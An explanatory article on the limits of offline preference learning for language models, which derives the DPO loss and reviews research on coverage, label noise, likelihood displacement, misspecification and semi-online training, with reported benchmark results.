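# Limits of offline preference learning: exploration, label noise and preference strength

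## How a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference learning trains a language model on a set of comparisons that stays fixed once training begins. For each comparison, a person or another AI system looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and only then train it on comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The standard offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in May 2023. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

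Researchers attribute three weaknesses to offline preference learning. The model doesn't generate responses during training, so it receives no feedback on any response outside the dataset. The loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, doesn't account for wrong labels. And because each label records only which response won, a strong preference counts the same as a near-tie. It is less clear whether all three weaknesses come from being offline, and the answer depends on how training works.

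### Policies, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the model is a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and π(y | x) denotes the probability of response y to prompt x. These probabilities are tiny, so their natural logarithms are easier to work with.

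In an invented example, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B claims that the sky reflects the sea. Before preference training, the model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −38, which makes the wrong answer about seven times as likely as the right one. A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the *reference model*, π_ref, and the training objective penalises the policy (the model being trained) for drifting from it. A rater reads both responses and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the verdict make a *preference pair*, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one.

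Raters disagree, so a theory of their choices needs probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, its reward r, and that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function σ of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

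If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 would pick A. A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The dataset does not include the 0.73 probability that a rater prefers A to B. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as a single draw with that probability, recorded as 1 or 0 from one rater's answer. About 27 in 100 draws will mark B as the winner even though no rater has made a mistake.

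The Bradley–Terry model idealises human preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that human preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. Raters also differ in what they like, which a single reward function cannot represent.

### Two routes from the same pairs

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. First, the developers train a *reward model*, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one score, r, for each response. Its loss on a pair is −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ). If it initially scores the chosen response A at 0.2 and the rejected response B at 0.6, the loss is 0.91. The loss falls to 0.31 once A's score is 1 higher than B's.

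In the second stage the policy writes a fresh response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards responses that score well. The responses are new, and some may resemble nothing in the dataset. The human labels are the same old ones, which the reward model extends to new text. The policy that the developers are looking for maximises

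(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term contains the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two responses were possible and the reference model split its probability evenly between them, a policy with a 73–27 split would have a KL divergence of 0.11. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could come to produce text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto one high-scoring response.

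The newer method uses no reward model and no sampling. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the policy directly on the pairs, much as one would train a classifier. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, their DPO model beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters preferred its summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The method's inventors reported these results themselves, on models of at most 6 billion parameters. Based on later comparisons, Lambert judges DPO slightly less effective than reinforcement learning, but it has stayed in use because it is simple.

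### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, and the first step is to find the policy that maximises it. Write the KL divergence out as an average, and the whole objective becomes the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Divide by −β. Maximising the objective is now the same as minimising the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β

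Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The result looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), except that this quantity does not sum to one over all responses and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), repairs that. The repair leaves behind a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π and so has no influence on which policy is best. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

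π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the reward difference is 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and A becomes far more likely than B. With β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7, so B, which began about seven times as likely as A, remains more likely.

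Nobody can apply this formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt. A and B answer the same prompt, so both their rewards contain the same term, β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so this term cancels. Each remaining quantity is the probability of a given response under a given model, which takes little computation.

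The last step puts the policy under training, π, in the place of π_opt. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, define the *margin* of a pair as

m = β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m). It has the same form as the reward model's loss, with the margin in place of the difference in reward. The quantity β log( π / π_ref ) acts as an implicit reward, and fitting it to the labels also trains the policy. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this.

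In theory, then, both methods produce the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even for raters who do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. But when one response wins every comparison with another, the best fit is an infinite difference in reward. This happens constantly in a dataset that compares most pairs of responses only once.

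### What one training step does

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, in small steps that each adjust the model's parameters. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

A step against this gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m), the pair's *weight*, sets the size of the push.

At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model. Both log-ratios are then zero, so m = 0 and the weight is σ(0) = 0.5 for every pair in the dataset, including the sky pair, where the model favours the wrong answer. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) state in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the log-ratio is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, whatever the preference data.

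Suppose that after some training, A's log-probability has risen from −40 to −35 and B's has fallen from −38 to −48. The log-ratios are +5 and −10. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the margin is 1.5 and the weight has dropped to 0.18, so the pair now changes the parameters much less. If training on other pairs had instead moved the margin to −1.5, the weight would be 0.82. DPO thus concentrates on pairs where the policy's implicit reward contradicts the label, which is sensible as long as the label is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is needed. When they used a simpler loss that raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without the weight, the model answered a summarisation prompt by repeating the word "when".

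In DPO, a pair's weight varies with the policy's own margin, but not with how much better the rater thought the chosen response was. Lambert's statement that DPO treats every pair with equal weight seems to contradict the formula, but it is true in this second respect.

The margin is also a difference, so quite different policies can have the same margin. If A had fallen to −45 and B to −58, the log-ratios would be −5 and −20, and the margin would again be 1.5. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both responses lose probability but the rejected one loses more, as a core issue with DPO. The probability they lose has to go to responses outside the pair.

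Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces −log σ(m) with the squared error (m − 1/2)², up to a constant factor. This loss is lowest at a margin of 1/2 and rises on either side, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Under either loss, the margin measures movement away from the reference model, so a pair can satisfy the loss while the policy still favours the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for IPO. For the sky pair, with β = 0.1, the target of 1/2 requires a shift of 5 in log-probability, which is enough to overturn B's initial lead of 2. With β = 1, the required shift is only 0.5, so the policy reaches zero loss while still favouring B, the wrong answer.

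### Offline and off-policy

None of these formulas specifies who wrote the responses. Writers on the subject often confuse two distinctions that matter here. Training is *offline* if the dataset is complete before training starts, and *online* if the policy generates new responses during training for a judge to compare. A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy, and *off-policy* otherwise. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning: an online method may use samples from any intermediate version of the policy, but an on-policy method consistently uses the current one.

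A fixed dataset can still start out on-policy. In the DPO paper's recipe, the reference model writes both responses and the policy begins as a copy of it, so the first update uses text from the model being trained. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, worked in roughly this way. Its developers had their fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, paired each of the two best-scoring attempts with each of the two worst, and ran DPO on the resulting 21,000 or so pairs with the same model as reference. As training changes the policy, the fixed data become more off-policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that datasets with at least one response from the SFT model did better in its experiments, and attributes this to the data being close to the policy's own output early in training.

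Often, though, another model wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues departed from their own recipe by using summarisation pairs from a different, similarly trained SFT model and dialogue pairs from an unknown large language model. For the dialogues, they fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, to narrow its mismatch with the unknown model.

DPO can be run online without changing its loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the policy is trained on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Each step uses new responses. *Humanline* (2025) does this in rounds of 1,024 prompts with eight responses each, and after every round the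 updated policy also becomes the new reference model. *Humanline* adds that RLHF at scale is typically asynchronous, with generation and updating running at the same time. Responses may then come from a copy of the policy that is a few updates old, which makes the training online but slightly off-policy.

| Source of the responses | New data during training? | On-policy? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
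| Another model | No (offline) | No | Dialogue pairs of Rafailov and colleagues |
| The starting model | No (offline) | Nearly, at first; less and less later | *OffSeeker* |
| The current policy, at every step | Yes (online) | Yes | Online DPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| A slightly older copy of the policy | Yes (online) | Nearly | Asynchronous training, as in *Humanline* |

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the field has no agreed definition of "online". It notes that some researchers call RLHF offline if the reward model never changes, arguing that a fixed reward model cannot keep standing in for the environment. The survey counts such training as online, as do Raheja and Pochhi. By this definition, online training involves new responses and new verdicts on them, but not necessarily new human labels.

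### Three places where methods differ

A model trained on the sky pair and thousands like it may still answer badly. There may be a third response, C, that is clearer than A but was never included in a pair. A tired rater may have meant to pick A and clicked on B. Or 99 raters in 100 might have chosen A, but the dataset records only that A won, which a 51–49 split could also have produced.

A developer can change where the responses come from, what the labels record, and how the loss uses them. Online DPO changes the source of the responses without changing the loss, and IPO changes the loss while using the same dataset. A label that gives a probability of preference, say 0.7, changes what the dataset records, but it helps only if the loss uses that probability. A developer could address a tired rater's mistaken click with a better label or with a loss that limits the effect of one bad label.

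Published classifications divide the field differently. Raheja and Pochhi sort methods by their preference model, by how they keep the policy close to the reference model, and by whether their data are online or offline. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, by Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, examines the loss, the policy used to normalise the log-probabilities (the reference model, in DPO) and the policy that supplied the data. Neither scheme treats the labels as a separate category, although two of the three weaknesses concern them.

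An experiment that compares offline DPO with full RLHF changes three things at once. RLHF trains on fresh responses, uses a reward model's scores in place of human labels, and has a different loss. If the RLHF model is better, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

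## Responses that the pairs say nothing about

In the sky example, response C is clearer than A but appears in no pair. Training on A and B may still make C more or less likely, and the DPO loss doesn't measure which. This problem can occur even when a prompt has only three possible responses.

### Two policies with the same loss

Call the responses y1, y2 and y3. The reference model writes y1 half the time, y2 half the time and y3 never, so only y1 and y2 appear in pairs. Raters prefer y1 in 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, consider two policies, P and Q:

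| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | Margin of y1 over y2 | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.405 | infinite |

The margin is log(0.6/0.5) − log(0.4/0.5) under P and log(0.3/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) under Q. Both equal about 0.405, because the ratio of y1 to y2 is 3 to 2 in both policies. Since σ(0.405) = 0.6, both policies also match the raters exactly. The loss depends only on this ratio, so more comparisons of y1 with y2 would never favour one policy over the other. Yet P maximises the RLHF objective, while Q assigns half its probability to a response that nobody has judged.

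*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-response case like this one to prove that DPO can fail. The policy's implicit rewards for y1 and y2 are both slightly below the true rewards, and the policy gives the leftover probability to y3. Because the reference model gives y3 zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's RLHF objective is minus infinity, however small the shortfall in rewards.

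Q's KL divergence would not be infinite in practice, because language models give every response at least some probability. If the reference model wrote y3 once in 1,000 times, the divergence would be about 2.8, still more than 100 times P's. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise a more serious reservation in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They point out that although the proof shows that a terrible policy can fit the pairs almost perfectly, it is unclear whether DPO would ever output that policy.

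### Global and local coverage

Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent the responses that a policy might give. Song and colleagues measure it with a ratio of probabilities, on the assumption that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. *Global coverage* holds if there is a constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

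A policy that always gives the same response meets the condition only if the reference model gives that response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Since there is such a policy for every response, the reference model must give every response at least that probability.

*Local coverage* asks this only of policies near the reference model. For any limit ε on the KL divergence, there must be a reasonably small constant C_ε such that

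π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_ε for every policy π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

If the reference model writes y3 once in 1,000 responses, C_glo is 1,000. But any policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the reference model gives y3 a probability of less than 4%, so C_0.1 is below 40.

The ratio determines how much a small error can grow. Suppose a reward estimate is off by 10 on y3 and exact on y1 and y2. The squared error averages 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 over the reference model's responses, but 50 over Q's responses.

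Song and colleagues use this to bound the shortfall, which is how far a trained policy falls below the best possible score on the RLHF objective. For DPO, the shortfall is at most proportional to C_glo · √e, where e is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. For RLHF, the constant is C_ε instead of C_glo, with ε = 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute reward the reward model can output. C_ε never exceeds C_glo, so the RLHF guarantee is at least as strong as the DPO one. Together with the counterexample, which they extend to IPO, these guarantees show that offline methods that learn by contrasting chosen with rejected responses need global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with an online KL penalty.

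The separation between RLHF and DPO depends on the reward limit R as well as on fresh sampling. In the formula for the best policy, rewards between −R and R can change a log-probability by at most 2R/β, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), has no such limit. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would also fail in the same example if the reward model gave y3 an infinite reward, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

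For whole responses, both constants are enormous. Response A to the sky prompt is ordinary, yet its log-probability under the reference model is −40, so C_glo is at least e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference model could still raise A's probability to 0.3%, which multiplies it by about 7 × 10^14. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence permits exponentially large ratios, so they assume outright that C_ε is reasonably small. The theorems compare two worst cases and don't predict how much better online training will do in practice. In one experiment, offline training on shuffled data from an online run still lagged behind online training, which suggests that coverage isn't the whole explanation.

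Offline methods need less coverage under other assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues assume that all log-probabilities are bounded and that the policy class contains one policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair, including pairs that never occur in the data. The data then need to cover only that policy, which roughly means including, in reasonable proportion, the responses it would give. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every policy, but the three-response example still fails it, because with bounded log-probabilities even the best policy gives y3 some small probability, and the pairs contain no y3.

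### What fresh samples do for the KL divergence

The penalty in the RLHF objective, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the *reverse* KL divergence. It averages over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. Half of Q's samples are y3. If the reference model again writes y3 once in 1,000 times, each of these samples contributes log(0.5/0.001), or 6.2, to the average. One or two samples from Q would reveal the problem, but the pairs contain only y1 and y2, whose log-ratios under Q are both negative.

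The *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it can be estimated from a fixed dataset. In the original example, where the reference model never writes y3, the forward KL is 0.02 for P and 0.71 for Q. It is higher for Q because the combined probability of y1 and y2 has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so an offline penalty could distinguish the two policies. DPO's derivation begins with a reverse KL penalty, but its final loss contains neither KL divergence and constrains only the relative probabilities of responses in the same pair. Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can fit the data well and still have an arbitrarily large forward KL divergence.

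Their remedy is Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, it computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch from the fixed dataset, then samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate and penalise the reverse KL divergence. HyPO needs neither preference labels for the new responses nor a reward model.

When a model of 2.8 billion parameters was trained to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%, with GPT-4 as judge. The KL divergence from the reference model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. A model half that size showed the same pattern. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the length-corrected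 win rate was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO.

HyPO uses fresh responses, as full RLHF does, but doesn't judge them. Its gains must therefore come from limiting drift, not from learning which new responses are good. Song and colleagues report that PPO still does better than HyPO on the summaries, so their theory may not account for everything that online RLHF contributes. They suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better.

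### Can offline training discover anything new?

A common argument says that it can't. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Every label compares two responses that are in the dataset.
2. The loss depends on the policy only through the probabilities of those responses.
3. If two policies differ only in how they share out the remaining probability among other responses, they have the same loss.
4. Training can discover a behaviour only if the loss favours policies that have it.
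5. Therefore offline training can't discover behaviour outside its pairs.

The first three steps are correct for DPO, as P and Q illustrate, but the fourth is too strong. An image classifier learns to recognise photographs outside its training set because it processes every photograph with the same parameters. A language model likewise produces all its responses with one set of parameters, so an update that raises the probability of A, which explains scattering, will probably raise the probability of C as well. It may also raise the probability of a fourth response, D, which mentions scattering but wrongly says that red light scatters more than blue.

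Song and colleagues prove that this kind of generalisation can find the best response. In a simplified version of their construction, the model represents each response by two numbers, and y2 is exactly halfway between y1 and y3. The true rewards of y1, y2 and y3 are 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, but the pairs include only y1 and y2. With β = 1, DPO learns from the pairs that the reward of y2 is one point higher than that of y1. Because the parameters are shared, the reward it implies for y3 is one point higher again, and the trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the pairs have become less likely, including y2, which raters preferred, while y3 has become the most likely response even though it was not in the training data.

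Now suppose that y3 is the worst of the three responses. The pairs are the same, so the policy still gives y3 two thirds of the probability.

Song and colleagues also simulated both kinds of case. In one simulation, the rewards of 100 responses depended on 16 shared features, and 10,000 pairs covered only the first 50 responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50, and made the preferred responses in the pairs less likely on average. Online RLHF did the same. In another simulation, with 500 responses, each reward was an independent random number between −10 and 10, so the rewards of the 250 responses in the pairs gave no information about the rest. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses.

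The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that offline training can reach behaviour outside its pairs, but the labels don't show whether that behaviour is good. C and D may both become more likely. Sampling from the policy would let a judge evaluate both, but only once the policy produces them. A rare response can take a very long time to appear unless a bonus favours untried responses.

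### Where the probability goes

Where a language model's lost probability goes is an empirical question. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss is also falling. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

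Their simplest experiment trains a model on a single prompt that asks whether it agrees with a statement, using one-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO. In every run, the probability of the preferred token dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the model switched to "Yes". Replacing DPO with IPO, or skipping the fine-tuning, gave similar results.

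This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It compares its internal state, a long list of numbers, with another list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In a simplified model, the state is a single number, and each token's score is that number multiplied by the token's degree of assent, which is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If training raises the state by 1, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. The loss falls because "No", the preferred token, has gained on "Never", but "Yes" has gained even more. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, in real models, the tokens that gain most are those whose lists align best with the *difference* between the preferred token's list and the other's. When the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the difference may point towards something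 unrelated or opposite.

For longer responses, they add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of a response, which gives one vector h for the chosen response and one for the rejected. Their similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

CHES = h(y_w) · h(y_l) − ‖h(y_w)‖²

They computed this score for every pair in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on 512-pair sets that differed in score. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the loss.

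In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO with the sole aim of teaching two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to every request and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs made the models refuse less. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Gemma 2B IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out requests.

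Each model had written its own pairs, so collecting responses from the starting model did not prevent the drop in refusal rates. Training on human-labeled pairs from many other models caused no such drop, and neither did training on the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the probability of the chosen response, also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates more. All three fixes are offline. The experiment didn't test continued sampling, which would at least have produced compliant answers for a judge to reject. Razin and colleagues note that DPO works well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

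Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a related pattern in which the rejected response's probability collapses, the chosen response stops improving, and probability disperses to unseen responses. They attribute this to the gradient of the DPO loss, which is larger with respect to the rejected response's probability than the chosen one's by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). The factor is 100 if the chosen response has probability 0.3 and the rejected one 0.003. This ratio overstates the imbalance, because training acts on the two log-probabilities with equal weight, and the paper's appendix finds that token-level gradients are similar in scale.

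Their experiments are better evidence. In a small simulated model with ten responses, two of which never appeared in pairs, the chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it as the probability of the rejected ones approached zero, while the unseen ones became more likely. The simulation ran for up to 2,000 passes over the same pairs, whereas developers usually make one. They also trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, on mathematics problems with four combinations of sources. Before training, GPT-4 gave full marks to an average of 44.5% of the model's answers across two tests.

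| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen log-probability per token | Rejected log-probability per token | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | The model itself | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| The model itself | A weaker model | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
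| Dataset solutions | A weaker model | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

The chosen responses lost probability only when the model had written both responses in a pair, and training on those pairs worked best. A falling chosen log-probability is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. Whether it is a problem depends on which responses gain probability instead, and Yan and colleagues measured that only in the simulation.

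The two papers seem to disagree about whether a model's own responses make good training pairs, perhaps because they built their pairs differently. Yan and colleagues took the best and worst of eight attempts at each problem and discarded problems where all the attempts were equally good or bad, so the two responses in each pair differed in quality. Most of the safety pairs in the other paper consisted of two refusals.

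### Full coverage and unlimited data

Better coverage of the possible responses doesn't guarantee a good policy. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO fails even though every response appears in the data, the reference model gives each the same probability, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

The difficulty comes from the *policy class*, the set of all policies a model can represent by changing its parameters. The derivation of DPO assumes that this set contains every possible distribution over responses. A real model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it can't adjust each response's probability independently. The implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) is restricted in the same way. If no policy in the class has an implicit reward that matches the true one, DPO is a *misspecified* estimator, meaning it can't return the correct answer. Gopalan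 and colleagues prove that it instead returns the closest available fit to the raters' preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the dataset.

In the example, responses a1, a2 and a3 have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so a2 is the best. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third. The model can't raise the probability of a1 without lowering that of a2.

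Suppose almost all the comparisons are between a1 and a3, and a1's true reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the margin of a1 over a3 is exactly θ, so DPO sets θ close to 1. The probabilities become 0.67 for a1, 0.09 for a2 and 0.24 for a3. Every label is drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, yet a2, the best response, has lost most of its probability, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to about 1.85. If most comparisons were instead between a1 and a2, θ would end near −0.5, a2 would rise to 0.51 and the average reward would increase to about 2.2. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the frequency of each comparison differs.

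RLHF with the same one-parameter model would avoid this if its reward model had learned the true rewards. It would evaluate policies by the average reward of their responses, and lowering θ from 0 raises that average regardless of which pairs the dataset emphasised. However, a reward model with its own restrictions could be misspecified too.

Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage is sufficient for DPO assumes that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. Global coverage holds in this example, with C_glo = 3, but no value of θ makes the implicit reward accurate on those responses, so their result doesn't apply. Global coverage prevents a small error in the implicit reward from growing, but it can't make the error small.

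Sampling new responses would change how often each pair occurs, since the policy's own probabilities would then determine which responses are compared. But online DPO would still be limited to the closest fit within the same policy class. Gopalan and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number that can absorb the part of the reward the policy class can't express, and a penalty confines the numbers to that role. The numbers are used only during training, and the pairs stay fixed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO and to 27.1% with DPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. We would expect such gains if misspecification was holding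 DPO back, but the experiments compare complete methods and don't measure how far the true reward lies from what the policy class can express.

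## What sampling from the current model adds

DPO uses the same loss offline and online, so a developer can choose how often to replace the training responses with new samples from the current model, from never to after every update. Experiments that vary this frequency can show what the new samples contribute.

### Refreshing the generator

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared online and offline training using two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They updated one copy, the trainer, and used the other, the generator, to write the responses. After every s updates, they copied the trainer's current weights to the generator. With s = 1, training is fully online. With s = 10, the responses come from a policy at most nine updates behind the trainer. With s = ∞, the weights are never copied, so every response comes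 from the starting model and training is offline.

The experiment used two kinds of task. For mathematics problems, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. The chosen response was a random correct attempt, and the rejected response was a random incorrect one. For everyday requests, which have no answer key, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. The experiment also included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to a prompt and raises or lowers the probability of each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

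| Training | s | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and the score is the percentage of correct answers over 50 attempts at each problem. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, for which a version of GPT-4 judges the responses. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and here GPT-4o judges the responses.

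Offline DPO produced about half of online DPO's improvement (6.3 of 11.3 points on Math500 and 25.9 of 55.8 on AlpacaEval), and refreshing the generator produced the rest. On mathematics, it made little difference whether the generator was refreshed after every update or every hundred. The four refreshed runs scored within 1.7 points of each other, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3. The interval mattered more for chat. Training was unstable at s = 100, and the run with s = 10 beat offline DPO by only 4.8 points on Arena-Hard. In this experiment, the source of the responses mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses, since replacing online DPO with GRPO changed every score by less than replacing offline DPO with online DPO did.

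The amount of feedback also changes with s, because the answer checker or the reward model judges every new response. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts. One pass through them took 32 updates, so the full 1,500 updates made about 47 passes. The offline run reused its original pairs on each pass, while the online run had new ones. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out prompts, which would limit the harm from repetition. Even so, part of the online advantage may come from seeing more judged responses, regardless of which version of the model wrote them.

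### The same number of verdicts

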